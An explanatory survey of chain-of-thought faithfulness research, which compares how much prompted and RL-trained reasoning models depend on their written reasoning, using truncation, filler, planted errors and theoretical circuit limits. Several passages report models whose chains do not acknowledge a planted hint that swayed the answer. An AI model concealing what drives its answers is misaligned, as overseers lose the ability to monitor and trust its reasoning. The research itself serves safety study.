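# Intervening on written reasoning: do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning depend on it more than prompted models?

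## The models compared and the ways of testing their reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. When a model writes out some working before it answers, that working becomes part of the input for the answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or simply the chain. Models that write one do better on many problems, especially in mathematics, and people who work on AI safety read chains hoping to learn how a model reached its answer.

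A model writes its chain of reasoning before its answer, but the chain may not produce the answer. The question alone may determine the answer, in which case the chain reaches the same answer without causing it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by reading the chain, but they can by intervening, which means changing the chain, holding everything else fixed and observing what the model does next. The chain is load-bearing if the answer depends on its content.

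The first experiments that intervened on written reasoning used models prompted to reason. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models to reason at length. Researchers disagree about whether these models depend on their written reasoning more than prompted models do, partly because the experiments used different kinds of model and different interventions. Greater dependence would be natural to expect, because training rewarded answers that the models reached through long chains of reasoning.

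### How each kind of model comes to write a chain

Prompted reasoning needs no special training. The user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", or a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning. These chains of reasoning tend to be short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the source of several of the tests described below, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected chains that averaged four sentences. Their model was a chat assistant and, like most such assistants, had already been trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences. The comparison with newer models is therefore mostly between different kinds of reward.

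Outcome-based reinforcement learning, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), rewards a model for a correct final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clean public case, R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had so far learned only to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, each a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. In mathematics a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The only other reward was for format, mainly for putting the chain between the right tags, so the reasoning itself was not graded.

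The training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an "advantage" A = (r − m) / s, where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring format, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

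Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not the answer needed it. Such training favours chains that lead to rewarded answers, which ought to select for useful working, but nothing in the formula separates useful working from padding within an attempt. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether the training makes answers depend on the written chain.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

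R1, the model DeepSeek built for general use, is a less pure case. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains. It then added a reward for keeping the chain in one language, and later added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score covers the chain as well as the reply, so both it and the language reward graded the chain to some extent.

A distilled model learns by imitation. While building R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 on reasoning problems, for which they kept only correct solutions. They fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on these samples to produce the "R1-Distill" models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used no reinforcement learning on these models, so no reward depended on a model's own answer. The models learned to predict each next token of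 the sample text, whether or not the answer needed it.

The distilled models are small enough for a university laboratory to run, so many intervention studies use them, sometimes under the plain label "R1", which causes confusion. An experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows the effects of imitating R1's chains and is at best indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that Qwen3-8B also skipped the reinforcement learning stages and learned from a larger model, whereas the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a reasoning stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B. Developers have a good reason to use distillation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) averages DeepSeek's own benchmark results and gets 71.55 for a distilled model against 58.45 for a counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone.

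Distilled models also behave differently from models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. The answer changed in 65% of cases for distilled models, 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models with reasoning-specific reinforcement learning. Using distilled models as stand-ins for the reinforcement learning group would therefore have given the opposite result. The test used mostly commonsense and analytical questions, where written reasoning helps little, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics. The training recipe for QwQ-32B, one of the two models in the reinforcement learning group, is also not fully public.

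### Six operations on one small problem

A model might be given this problem: "A bakery fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 48 of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does it fill?" It might write, "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls. After the sale, 36 remain. 36 rolls fill 9 bags," and then answer 9. Researchers have interfered with chains of reasoning like this one in six basic ways.

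| Operation | What stands between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Cut the chain | "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls." |
| Erase it | Nothing, or a row of dots |
| Delete a step | "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls. 36 rolls fill 9 bags." |
| Shuffle it | "36 rolls fill 9 bags. Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls. After the sale, 36 remain." |
| Plant an error | "Seven trays of 12 make 88 rolls." |
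| Change the budget | A new chain of a different length, perhaps "84, 36, 9" |

Deleting and shuffling remove very little information here. The deleted number, 36, still appears in the next sentence, and the 9 is visible after either change, so a model that still answers 9 may have copied it. A careful experiment has to remove the stated result as well, because otherwise the test shows almost nothing.

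The same example shows why it helps to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it yields the answer on its own. "36 rolls fill 9 bags" is sufficient. The sentence about the trays is not necessary so long as the last sentence remains, although a model that could not work out 84 might never have written the last sentence.

Erasing the reasoning in two ways helps separate the effect of its words from the effect of the computation the model performs while processing them. An empty chain removes both, while a chain of dots removes the words but leaves room for the computation. If dots helped as much as sentences do, the content of the sentences could hardly matter.

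A thinking budget, which is a limit or target for the number of reasoning tokens, is a less precise intervention. A hard limit in effect truncates the chain. A target may lead the model to write a different chain from the start, so length and content change together. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows accuracy rising smoothly with the budget on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. This is good evidence that longer reasoning helps Qwen3's largest model, but it does not show which parts of the reasoning raised accuracy.

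### Forced answers and free continuation

After changing a model's chain of thought, researchers can either force an answer or allow free continuation. To force an answer, they add a fixed phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" after the altered text, and the model must complete it immediately. In free continuation, the model can generate any amount of further reasoning before it answers.

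Whether the model is forced to answer immediately or allowed to continue reasoning can change what a result means. Suppose the altered chain ends with the false statement that seven trays hold 88 rolls. If a forced answer is 10, the model has used the 88 (88 less 48 is 40, which fills 10 bags). If it is 9, the false number had no effect. Under free continuation, a 9 is ambiguous. The error may have had no influence, or the model may have written "wait, 7 times 12 is 84" and corrected it, which requires close use of the chain. Counting unchanged answers does not distinguish these cases. R1-Zero's increasing use of "wait" and "verify" suggests that the problem will be worse for reasoning models, so somebody has to read their continuations.

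Forced answers also have limits. Researchers often cut a chain after every sentence and force an answer each time to find the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. If forcing after the first bakery sentence gives a wrong answer, the model needed something more, but the first sentence may still have been useful. A model that normally finishes its reasoning has also had little practice at answering halfway, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the interruption.

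Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran both designs on the same chains. They took one correct and one incorrect chain from a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for each of ten hard mathematics problems. In the forced design, they stopped the chain at each sentence and collected 100 immediate answers. In the other, they let the model continue to the end, also 100 times per sentence, and compared runs that kept the sentence with runs where the model had written something with a different meaning in its place. In both designs, they measured a sentence's importance by the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between the distributions of answers with and without the sentence.

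The two methods ranked sentences differently. Forced answers gave the most weight to sentences that calculate, while free continuation gave the most weight to sentences that set a plan or that express doubt and turn back. The researchers' explanation is that a calculation changes the immediate answer, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation inevitable. Their chains averaged 144 sentences, compared with four in the prompted chains of Lanham and colleagues. The problems were also harder, but deleting one step is plainly a different treatment when the chains differ so much in length.

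### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the rate of changed answers, which is how often the answer after the intervention differs from the original one. Accuracy lost is the fall in the share of correct answers. The two can differ considerably. Suppose a model first gets 80 of 100 problems right. After an intervention, 10 right answers become wrong, 6 wrong answers become right, and 4 wrong answers change to different wrong answers. The model has changed 20% of its answers but lost only 4 percentage points of accuracy.

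Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that chance variation and sensitivity to wording alone switch about 1% to 5% of answers. If an intervention changes a similar share of answers, the effect needs to be compared with a control condition before anyone relies on it.

A third measure, relative effect, divides the accuracy lost by the most that the model could have lost. A model that falls from 0.9 to 0 has a larger raw loss than one that falls from 0.7 to 0, but both have a relative effect of 100%. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Correlation or Causation* for their causal analysis of question, thinking, written solution and answer. In one of their tests, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers fell from 0.99 to 0.652 when they randomised the written solution. That loss of 0.338 is a relative effect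 of 34.1% (0.338 / 0.99).

The 34.1% figure comes from intervening on the solution, which a reasoning model usually writes after a long stretch of thinking. Randomising the thinking and leaving the solution in place lowered the score by 0.2%. Fu and colleagues also warn against comparing relative effects across different interventions. They measure these effects against a floor of zero, which suits multiplication better than multiple choice, because guessing on a four-option test scores about 0.25. On such a test, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is 25% of the whole score but 36% of the part above guessing.

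None of these measures can detect dependence on the chain when the model can solve the task without it. A strong model will answer the bakery problem correctly with no chain, so every operation in the table except the planted error would probably show an effect near zero. That result would reflect how easy the problem is as much as it reflects the model.

All of this concerns dependence, meaning whether the answer would differ if the chain did. Disclosure is a separate property, meaning whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers test disclosure by planting a hint in the prompt and leaving the chain unaltered. Chua and Evans told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, and had a second model judge whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1's chains did so 59% of the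 time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. This difference does not prove that R1 depends more on its chain, because a chain can acknowledge the hint when the hint had already fixed the answer, and a chain that never mentions the hint can still lead the model to the professor's option. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observed both patterns.

### Which models allow which tests

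Most of the operations require a researcher to read the chain and put an altered version back. This is mechanically easy because, as the developer Armin Ronacher points out, a reasoning trace is ordinary text, separated from the final answer by special markers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can edit that text and restart the model from any point. Open weights also permit a subtler kind of deletion, in which the researcher leaves a sentence in place but blocks the model's attention to it. Bogdan and colleagues used this method.

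Outside researchers could not run such tests on o1 because OpenAI withheld its raw chains of thought. The company's explanation, quoted in the developer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains itself. Users got a summary written by a model, and deleting a sentence from that summary would tell a researcher nothing about the underlying reasoning. OpenAI continued to withhold the chains with GPT-5. The developer Sean Goedecke explains that the company can keep that model's chain on its own servers and remove it before sending the reply to the customer.

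OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception, because their raw chain of thought is available for analysis and safety research, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the 20-billion-parameter version as trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than by distillation. For o1 and other models with hidden chains, outsiders can change the prompt or, if the service allows it, the thinking budget, and compare the answers.

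## What interventions found in prompted reasoning

Most research on prompted reasoning builds on 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, almost all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including grade-school science questions (ARC), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA).

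The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no worked examples. The assistant's reply opened with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote its chain, and a second user message asked for the single most likely answer. The team collected 100 chains for each question, and 89% of the chains were three to six sentences long.

### Four tests of a short chain

The early-answering test made the assistant answer after every sentence of each chain, and once with no chain at all. In the added-mistakes test, a second model, which was given worked examples, rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant continued reasoning from there before answering. One AQuA question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The right answer was 7.2%, but when the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was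 not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

A chain could also raise accuracy for reasons that have little to do with its stated content, such as useful information hidden in its wording. To test this, the researchers had a model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, and then let the assistant finish the chain. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks. To test whether the extra computation alone would help, they also replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. The dots did not raise accuracy, and on some tasks they lowered it slightly. The gains from reasoning seem to have come from the content of the chains, at least for this model, which had not been trained to use dots.

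### The area over the curve

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues turned the early answers into one score, the area over the curve (AOC). The curve plots the share of forced answers that match the final answer against the share of the chain the model has seen. It ends at 100% because the answer given after the full chain is the final answer. The area above the curve is larger when more answers change and when they settle later.

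Suppose a model solves 100 problems like the bakery one, always in three sentences. With no chain, 40 of its forced answers match its final answers. With one sentence 50 match, with two 80, and with all three 100. The shares that don't match are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If straight lines join these points, the area under them is (0.55 + 0.35 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.33. Real chains vary in length, so the score weights the area for each length by how common that length is. If three quarters of the chains had three sentences and an area of 0.33, and the rest had five sentences and an area of 0.20, the score for the task would be 0.30.

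| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model depended on its chain of thought much more for algebra than for easy science. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the algebra benchmark, but less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks.

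A model can also depend on the chain without gaining much accuracy from it. LogiQA had the second-highest score, yet the chain raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, so it must have changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Without a chain, the model did worst on AQuA and LogiQA. The researchers suggested that it relied more on its reasoning when it could not do the task otherwise.

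### Model size and the confound with accuracy

If that explanation is right, a more capable model should depend less on its chain of thought for the same task. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a series of assistants with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often the answer differed with and without a chain, which is equivalent to early answering with the whole chain removed.

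The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than models of every other size on six. The researchers explained this result by saying that the largest models can often predict the answer without the chain of thought, while models with fewer than 13 billion parameters cannot yet use one. On addition problems, which the researchers could make harder by including more numbers, models depended on the chain less when they were larger and when the problems were easier.

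Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) objected in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that the with-and-without comparison partly measures accuracy and a preference for certain answer letters. A model that is 92% accurate both with and without a chain must give the same answer to at least 84% of questions, because the two sets of errors cover at most 16%. As an example of letter preference, the smallest model they tested, a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, gave the same answer with and without a chain on 99.6% of AQuA questions while getting only a quarter right.

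They repeated the comparison on three families of open models. To adjust for letter bias, they divided each model's same-answer rate by how often it chose the same letter, without a chain, after they shuffled the options. The adjusted rate correlated strongly with accuracy, with an R² (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.74, up from 0.025 before the adjustment. Some of that increase comes from the formula. A model that follows the content of the options changes its letter when they move, so accurate models get a smaller divisor and a higher score.

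A further check in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers showed the options in one order without the chain and in a different order with it, then counted how often the model chose the same content both times. R² was even higher, at 0.86, and the smallest Pythia model's agreement rate on AQuA fell from 99.6% to 24%, close to chance.

The apparent independence of very small models was therefore largely a bias toward particular answer letters, at least in the models that outsiders could test. The trend among larger models held up better. Llama 2 gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 76% of ARC Easy questions at 7 billion parameters, 83% at 13 billion and 92% at 70 billion. When the order of the options differed, the rates still rose, from 67% to 75% to 89%. They did not rise comparably on AQuA, where even the largest Llama 2 model got most questions wrong.

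Bentham and colleagues conclude that the same-answer rate is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because it would classify nearly every accurate model as unfaithful. The rate still measures dependence in a narrow sense, since the model reached the same answer without the chain. But as with the bakery problem, a low dependence score on an easy task is little evidence of how training shaped the model. The same caution applies to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models.

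If larger models depend less on the chain only because they can answer directly, the decline should disappear on a task that no model can do directly. Xin (2026) built such a task for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* and ran it on 25 open models, with three worked examples in the prompt and Qwen3's thinking mode switched off. The model tracks four letters as they swap boxes and writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

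The smallest Qwen3 models gave the answer that followed from the false arrangement 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time. Without a chain of thought, the capable models averaged about 4% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, the rate expected from guessing among 24 arrangements.

On this task, a model's dependence on its written steps had a 0.99 correlation with its ability to write correct ones. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that cannot track the boxes cannot carry an error forward either. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own earlier steps had been right, dependence still rose with size among the 12 more capable models. Larger models thus seem to depend more on their chains in tasks they can't do without them, and less in other tasks.

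### Fine-tuning and newer chat models

Further training can also change how much a model depends on its written reasoning. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions. They then repeated the early-answering, dots and paraphrase tests. The training data contained answers without reasoning, except in mathematics.

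The two GPT models barely changed. After training on the medical benchmark MedQA or the commonsense benchmark CosmosQA, Llama 3 generally kept its answer more often when the researchers cut its chain or replaced part of it with dots. But fine-tuning had also damaged the chains. In one example, the model wrote almost the same sentence about a patient's painful eye at every step, so cutting a chain like that removes very little.

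This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because training on bare answers gives the chain no part in producing them, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards answers that come after a chain. Further training also doesn't always lower dependence on the chain. On Xin's box task, base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion or more parameters differed by less than 3 percentage points, again counting only problems where the earlier steps were correct.

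In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran modified versions of all four 2023 tests on newer chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Models can recall less in languages with little training text, so changing the language varied how easily they could recall an answer.

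In one test, the researchers tried to replace a single word in the chain with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. On mathematics and logic questions, average dependence on the chain was about the same across languages. These results fit the older explanation that models use the chain when they cannot recall the answer.

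The Yoruba figure needs some caution because the models produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, against 97% in English, and their accuracy on that 35% was close to guessing. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions remained after controlling for chain length and confidence in the answer, but it shrank in stricter subsets of the data. The results also did not clearly match the 2023 paraphrase finding. Rewording changed 16% of answers, twice as many as the one-word errors did, though Resck and colleagues think their paraphrases altered the chains too much to count as harmless.

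The tests may also work better on some models than on others. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measures how well they identify unfaithful chains using kappa, which scores agreement beyond chance, with 100 being perfect. On AQuA, the added-mistakes test scored 54 for Llama 3.1 8B but 11 for Qwen2.5 7B. Early answering scored 34 for the Llama model and slightly below zero for GPT-4o.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

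In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested a reasoning model that appeared to depend more on its chain of thought than a chat model did. When they replaced the chains with three dots, the answer changed considerably more often for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode than for Llama-3.3-70B. But the two models also differ in family, size and numerical precision, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning training caused the difference. The test also covered only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer and the chain had not mentioned the hint.

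The same problems can be harder for one model than for another, because a model with more training in mathematics may solve more of them without a chain of thought. A fair comparison would measure each model's accuracy without a chain and focus on problems that neither can solve that way. It would also vary the difficulty, as Xin did with the number of swaps, to show where each model starts to need its chain.

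Some prompts include worked examples, as Fu and colleagues' prompts for GPT-3.5 did. Leaving these examples out of the no-chain condition would change more than the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a better baseline, which keeps the examples and removes only their reasoning.

Chain length directly affects the area over the curve. A model that never reaches its final answer without all three sentences of its chain scores 0.83, again with straight lines between the points. If it writes three more sentences to check the result, its score falls to 0.42, although it needs the first three as much as before. Reasoning models often check their work, so they could get low scores for this reason alone. Reporting the number of sentences or tokens a model needs, as well as the share of the chain, would avoid some of the problem.

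Answer format can change which part of a chain appears to matter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that on one set of grade-school mathematics chains that end by stating the answer, damage near the end affected two small models from different families most. On a different set of problems, damage near the beginning mattered most. Because the two sets differ in other ways, the study includes a control that removes the stated answer from the same 100 mathematics examples. A comparison between prompted and reasoning models needs the same control, because a model can copy the answer from the last line of the chain.

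## What theory says a model can do without its reasoning

The tests on prompted models suggested that a model depends on its chain of thought when it can't do the task directly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with proven limits on what it can do directly. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses these limits to work out how accurate a model can be after a researcher erases its chain. The results apply to every transformer with a fixed number of layers, regardless of its training.

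### Why one pass allows a limited number of steps

A transformer computes each token in one pass through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, using what the layer below produced at the same position and earlier ones. Information only moves up the stack during a pass, so a model with 32 layers can do about 32 rounds of computation in sequence. A longer prompt increases the amount of text processed in each round but not the number of rounds.

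Writing a token does add rounds, because the token leaves the top of the stack and returns at the bottom as input that the next pass can build on. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the length of the chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

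Many long calculations can be done in relatively few rounds of simultaneous steps. A machine with enough adders can sum a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. With gates that can count all their inputs at once, the sum takes a fixed number of rounds, however many numbers there are. Tasks like this are called parallelisable, while serial tasks need more rounds as the input grows.

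Suppose the row of letters ABCDE can be rearranged by two moves. Move P brings the third letter to the front, and move Q brings the last letter to the middle. The sequence P, Q, P, Q gives CABDE, CAEBD, ECABD and finally ECDAB. The sequence P, P, Q, Q contains the same moves but ends at BCDEA, so the final row depends on the order of the moves as well as how many times each is used.

P and Q belong to A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Multiplying elements means applying the rearrangements one after another. He and colleagues gave models n random elements of A5 and asked for the product, so a guess is right one time in 60. A chain that lists the running product, as above, makes the problem easy, because each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next element.

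The comparison group, Z60, also has 60 elements, but it works like a clock face. Each element moves the minute hand forward by some number of minutes, and the product is the total, less any full turns. Order doesn't matter, so a model can add all the moves at once.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues treat one pass as a shallow circuit, a network of logic gates whose depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant as the input grows. The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC0. Any fixed number of passes is also a shallow circuit, because the sum of their depths is still constant.

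The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(n) = the maximum of P[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C with depth at most d and at most n^s gates

Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and d and s are constants that do not change as n grows. If d and s could grow with n, a circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length, and every task would have a ceiling of 1.

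A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed margin on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the guessing rate. Li and colleagues' older term, "inherently serial", requires only that every shallow circuit fail on some input, possibly a very rare one. Suppose that nearly all A5 sequences contained at most three elements other than the identity. A shallow circuit could find those elements and multiply them, so it would almost always be right, even though no shallow circuit handles every sequence.

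The table compares the ceilings of four groups with the accuracy that small transformers reached on 128 elements when they had to answer in one pass.

| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 (clock) | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| S5 (all 120 rearrangements) | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

In S5, a shallow circuit can count the moves that need an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the answers. There is no such shortcut in A5. In A4 × Z5, the order of multiplication matters, but the group is "solvable", meaning it can be broken into commutative parts. A shallow circuit can therefore compute its products exactly, though training produced only part of that circuit.

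The limits for S5 and A5 depend on a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, that shallow circuits can't compute everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. The general theorems don't depend on it.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

The Necessity theorem concerns erasing, which here means replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. Let a be the model's accuracy with its own chain, e its accuracy after erasing, and c the ceiling. Then

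e ≤ c, and so a − e ≥ a − c.

The proof starts from the fact that the researcher discards the model's original chain, so that chain cannot affect the answer. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement from the question alone. The model then reads the question and the replacement and answers in one pass, or in a few passes if the answer has several tokens. Joining these stages gives a circuit that is still shallow, and no shallow circuit can score above the ceiling.

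Reinforcement learning can raise the model's accuracy, a, but can't change the ceiling, c. If training raised accuracy on long A5 sequences from 0.30 to 0.80, the minimum loss from erasing the reasoning would rise from 0.28 to 0.78. A better prompt that raised accuracy by the same amount would have the same effect. On a task with a ceiling of 1, the theorem doesn't require any loss. On this account, training determines whether the model writes a chain that contributes as much as the task requires.

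The Depth theorem concerns how the model produces the chain. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to imitate the model's chains, and let η be the average total variation distance between the two sets of chains, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem gives

a − c ≤ η.

For a model with an accuracy of 0.80 on long A5 sequences, every shallow imitation must therefore be at least 0.78 away. The model can't plan the whole chain in a fixed number of passes and then write it down, so later tokens have to build on earlier ones, over a number of rounds that grows with the input. By the same argument, no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

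The Locality theorem covers changes that keep some of the chain, such as shuffling or cutting it. Let e′ be the accuracy after any such change, and r the best accuracy that a shallow circuit could reach by reading the question and the changed chain. Then

e′ ≤ r.

If a model still answers correctly after its chain is changed, the question and the changed chain together must contain the answer in a form the model can read in one pass. A wrong answer doesn't show that the answer is missing, because the model may fail to read it. In a study by He and colleagues, two transformers built by hand wrote identical chains and were always right. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the chains, one transformer still answered every problem correctly and the other did no better than guessing. Two models that they trained on the same chains responded to shuffling in similar ways, so ordinary training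 may rarely produce such a pair. Even so, a loss of accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that the order of the chain held information the model needed.

### Tests on small transformers

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch. Models that learned to write the running product for A5 were always right on sequences of up to 128 elements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the guessing rate of 0.0167.

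To test reinforcement learning, the researchers trained four-layer models on worked chains for 3,000 steps, then for 1,500 more with one of three common reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, RLOO or PPO), rewarding only correct final answers. On sequences of 32 elements, the final models' accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 with the chains erased. The researchers had first tried starting from models that were already always right, but those models didn't change, because every attempt earned the same reward and the algorithm had nothing to reinforce.

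Other models had to answer in one pass, and were trained on the correct running product at every position. With two layers they could track the product of about 8 elements of A5, with four layers about 30, and with eight about 110. Accuracy collapsed on longer sequences. This is the clearest evidence in the paper for a limit on sequential steps, because the models had been given every intermediate result in training.

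The erasing results are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because erasing a model's chain can destroy its accuracy even on a task that doesn't need one. On Z60, where the ceiling is 1, models trained without a chain were right nearly every time, but models trained to write one also fell to the guessing rate when it was erased.

Some failures that seem to come from limited depth must also come from training. Four-layer models trained to write only every second running product, or fewer, never did better than guessing. Yet after more detailed training, a model of the same depth can multiply about 30 elements in one pass, so multiplying two should be easy. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, likewise point to evidence that transformers need written steps in practice for many problems that shallow circuits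 can solve.

### The same task in words

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the A5 task. They presented the 60 elements as orientations of an object, with names such as "Upright-North", and the prompt listed the rotations along with a table of the resulting orientations. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model scored 0.62 on four rotations, 0.29 on eight and 0.04 on sixteen. The token limit may explain some of that decline. With filler instead of reasoning, no model scored above 0.03 at any length.

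The researchers expected filler to do almost no harm on the parallelisable groups, but they report that this prediction failed. On four elements of Z60, the largest model's score fell from 0.60 to 0.01, much as it did on A5. Qwen3 seems to work through the sequence one element at a time even where a shortcut exists. Multiplying four elements of A5 in pairs also takes only two rounds, so the model fails without a chain because of what it has learned, not because it lacks depth.

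These controls seem to conflict with *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which reports that written reasoning helped on serial benchmarks but not on parallelisable ones. The two findings are compatible if the models in that study had already learned to solve its parallelisable tasks in one pass. The high theoretical limit on what a model can compute in one pass makes that possible but doesn't guarantee it.

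Xin's box-tracking task is similar. Capable models could only guess at it without a chain, but the rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, so the task's theoretical ceiling without a chain is 1.

### MATH-500, AIME and the GRPO checkpoints

No one knows how accurate a model could be on a real mathematics benchmark without its reasoning, but researchers can measure how much accuracy falls when they remove it. He et al. altered the written reasoning of three distilled R1 models and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and forced an answer after each change. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60. For Qwen3-32B, the drop was 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and 0.69 on the 2025 AIME.

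Without a chain, the models still answered between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. The researchers describe this as the part of the benchmark that a model solves without serial computation. It is only a lower limit on what a model could do in one pass, since different training might let it answer more of the problems directly.

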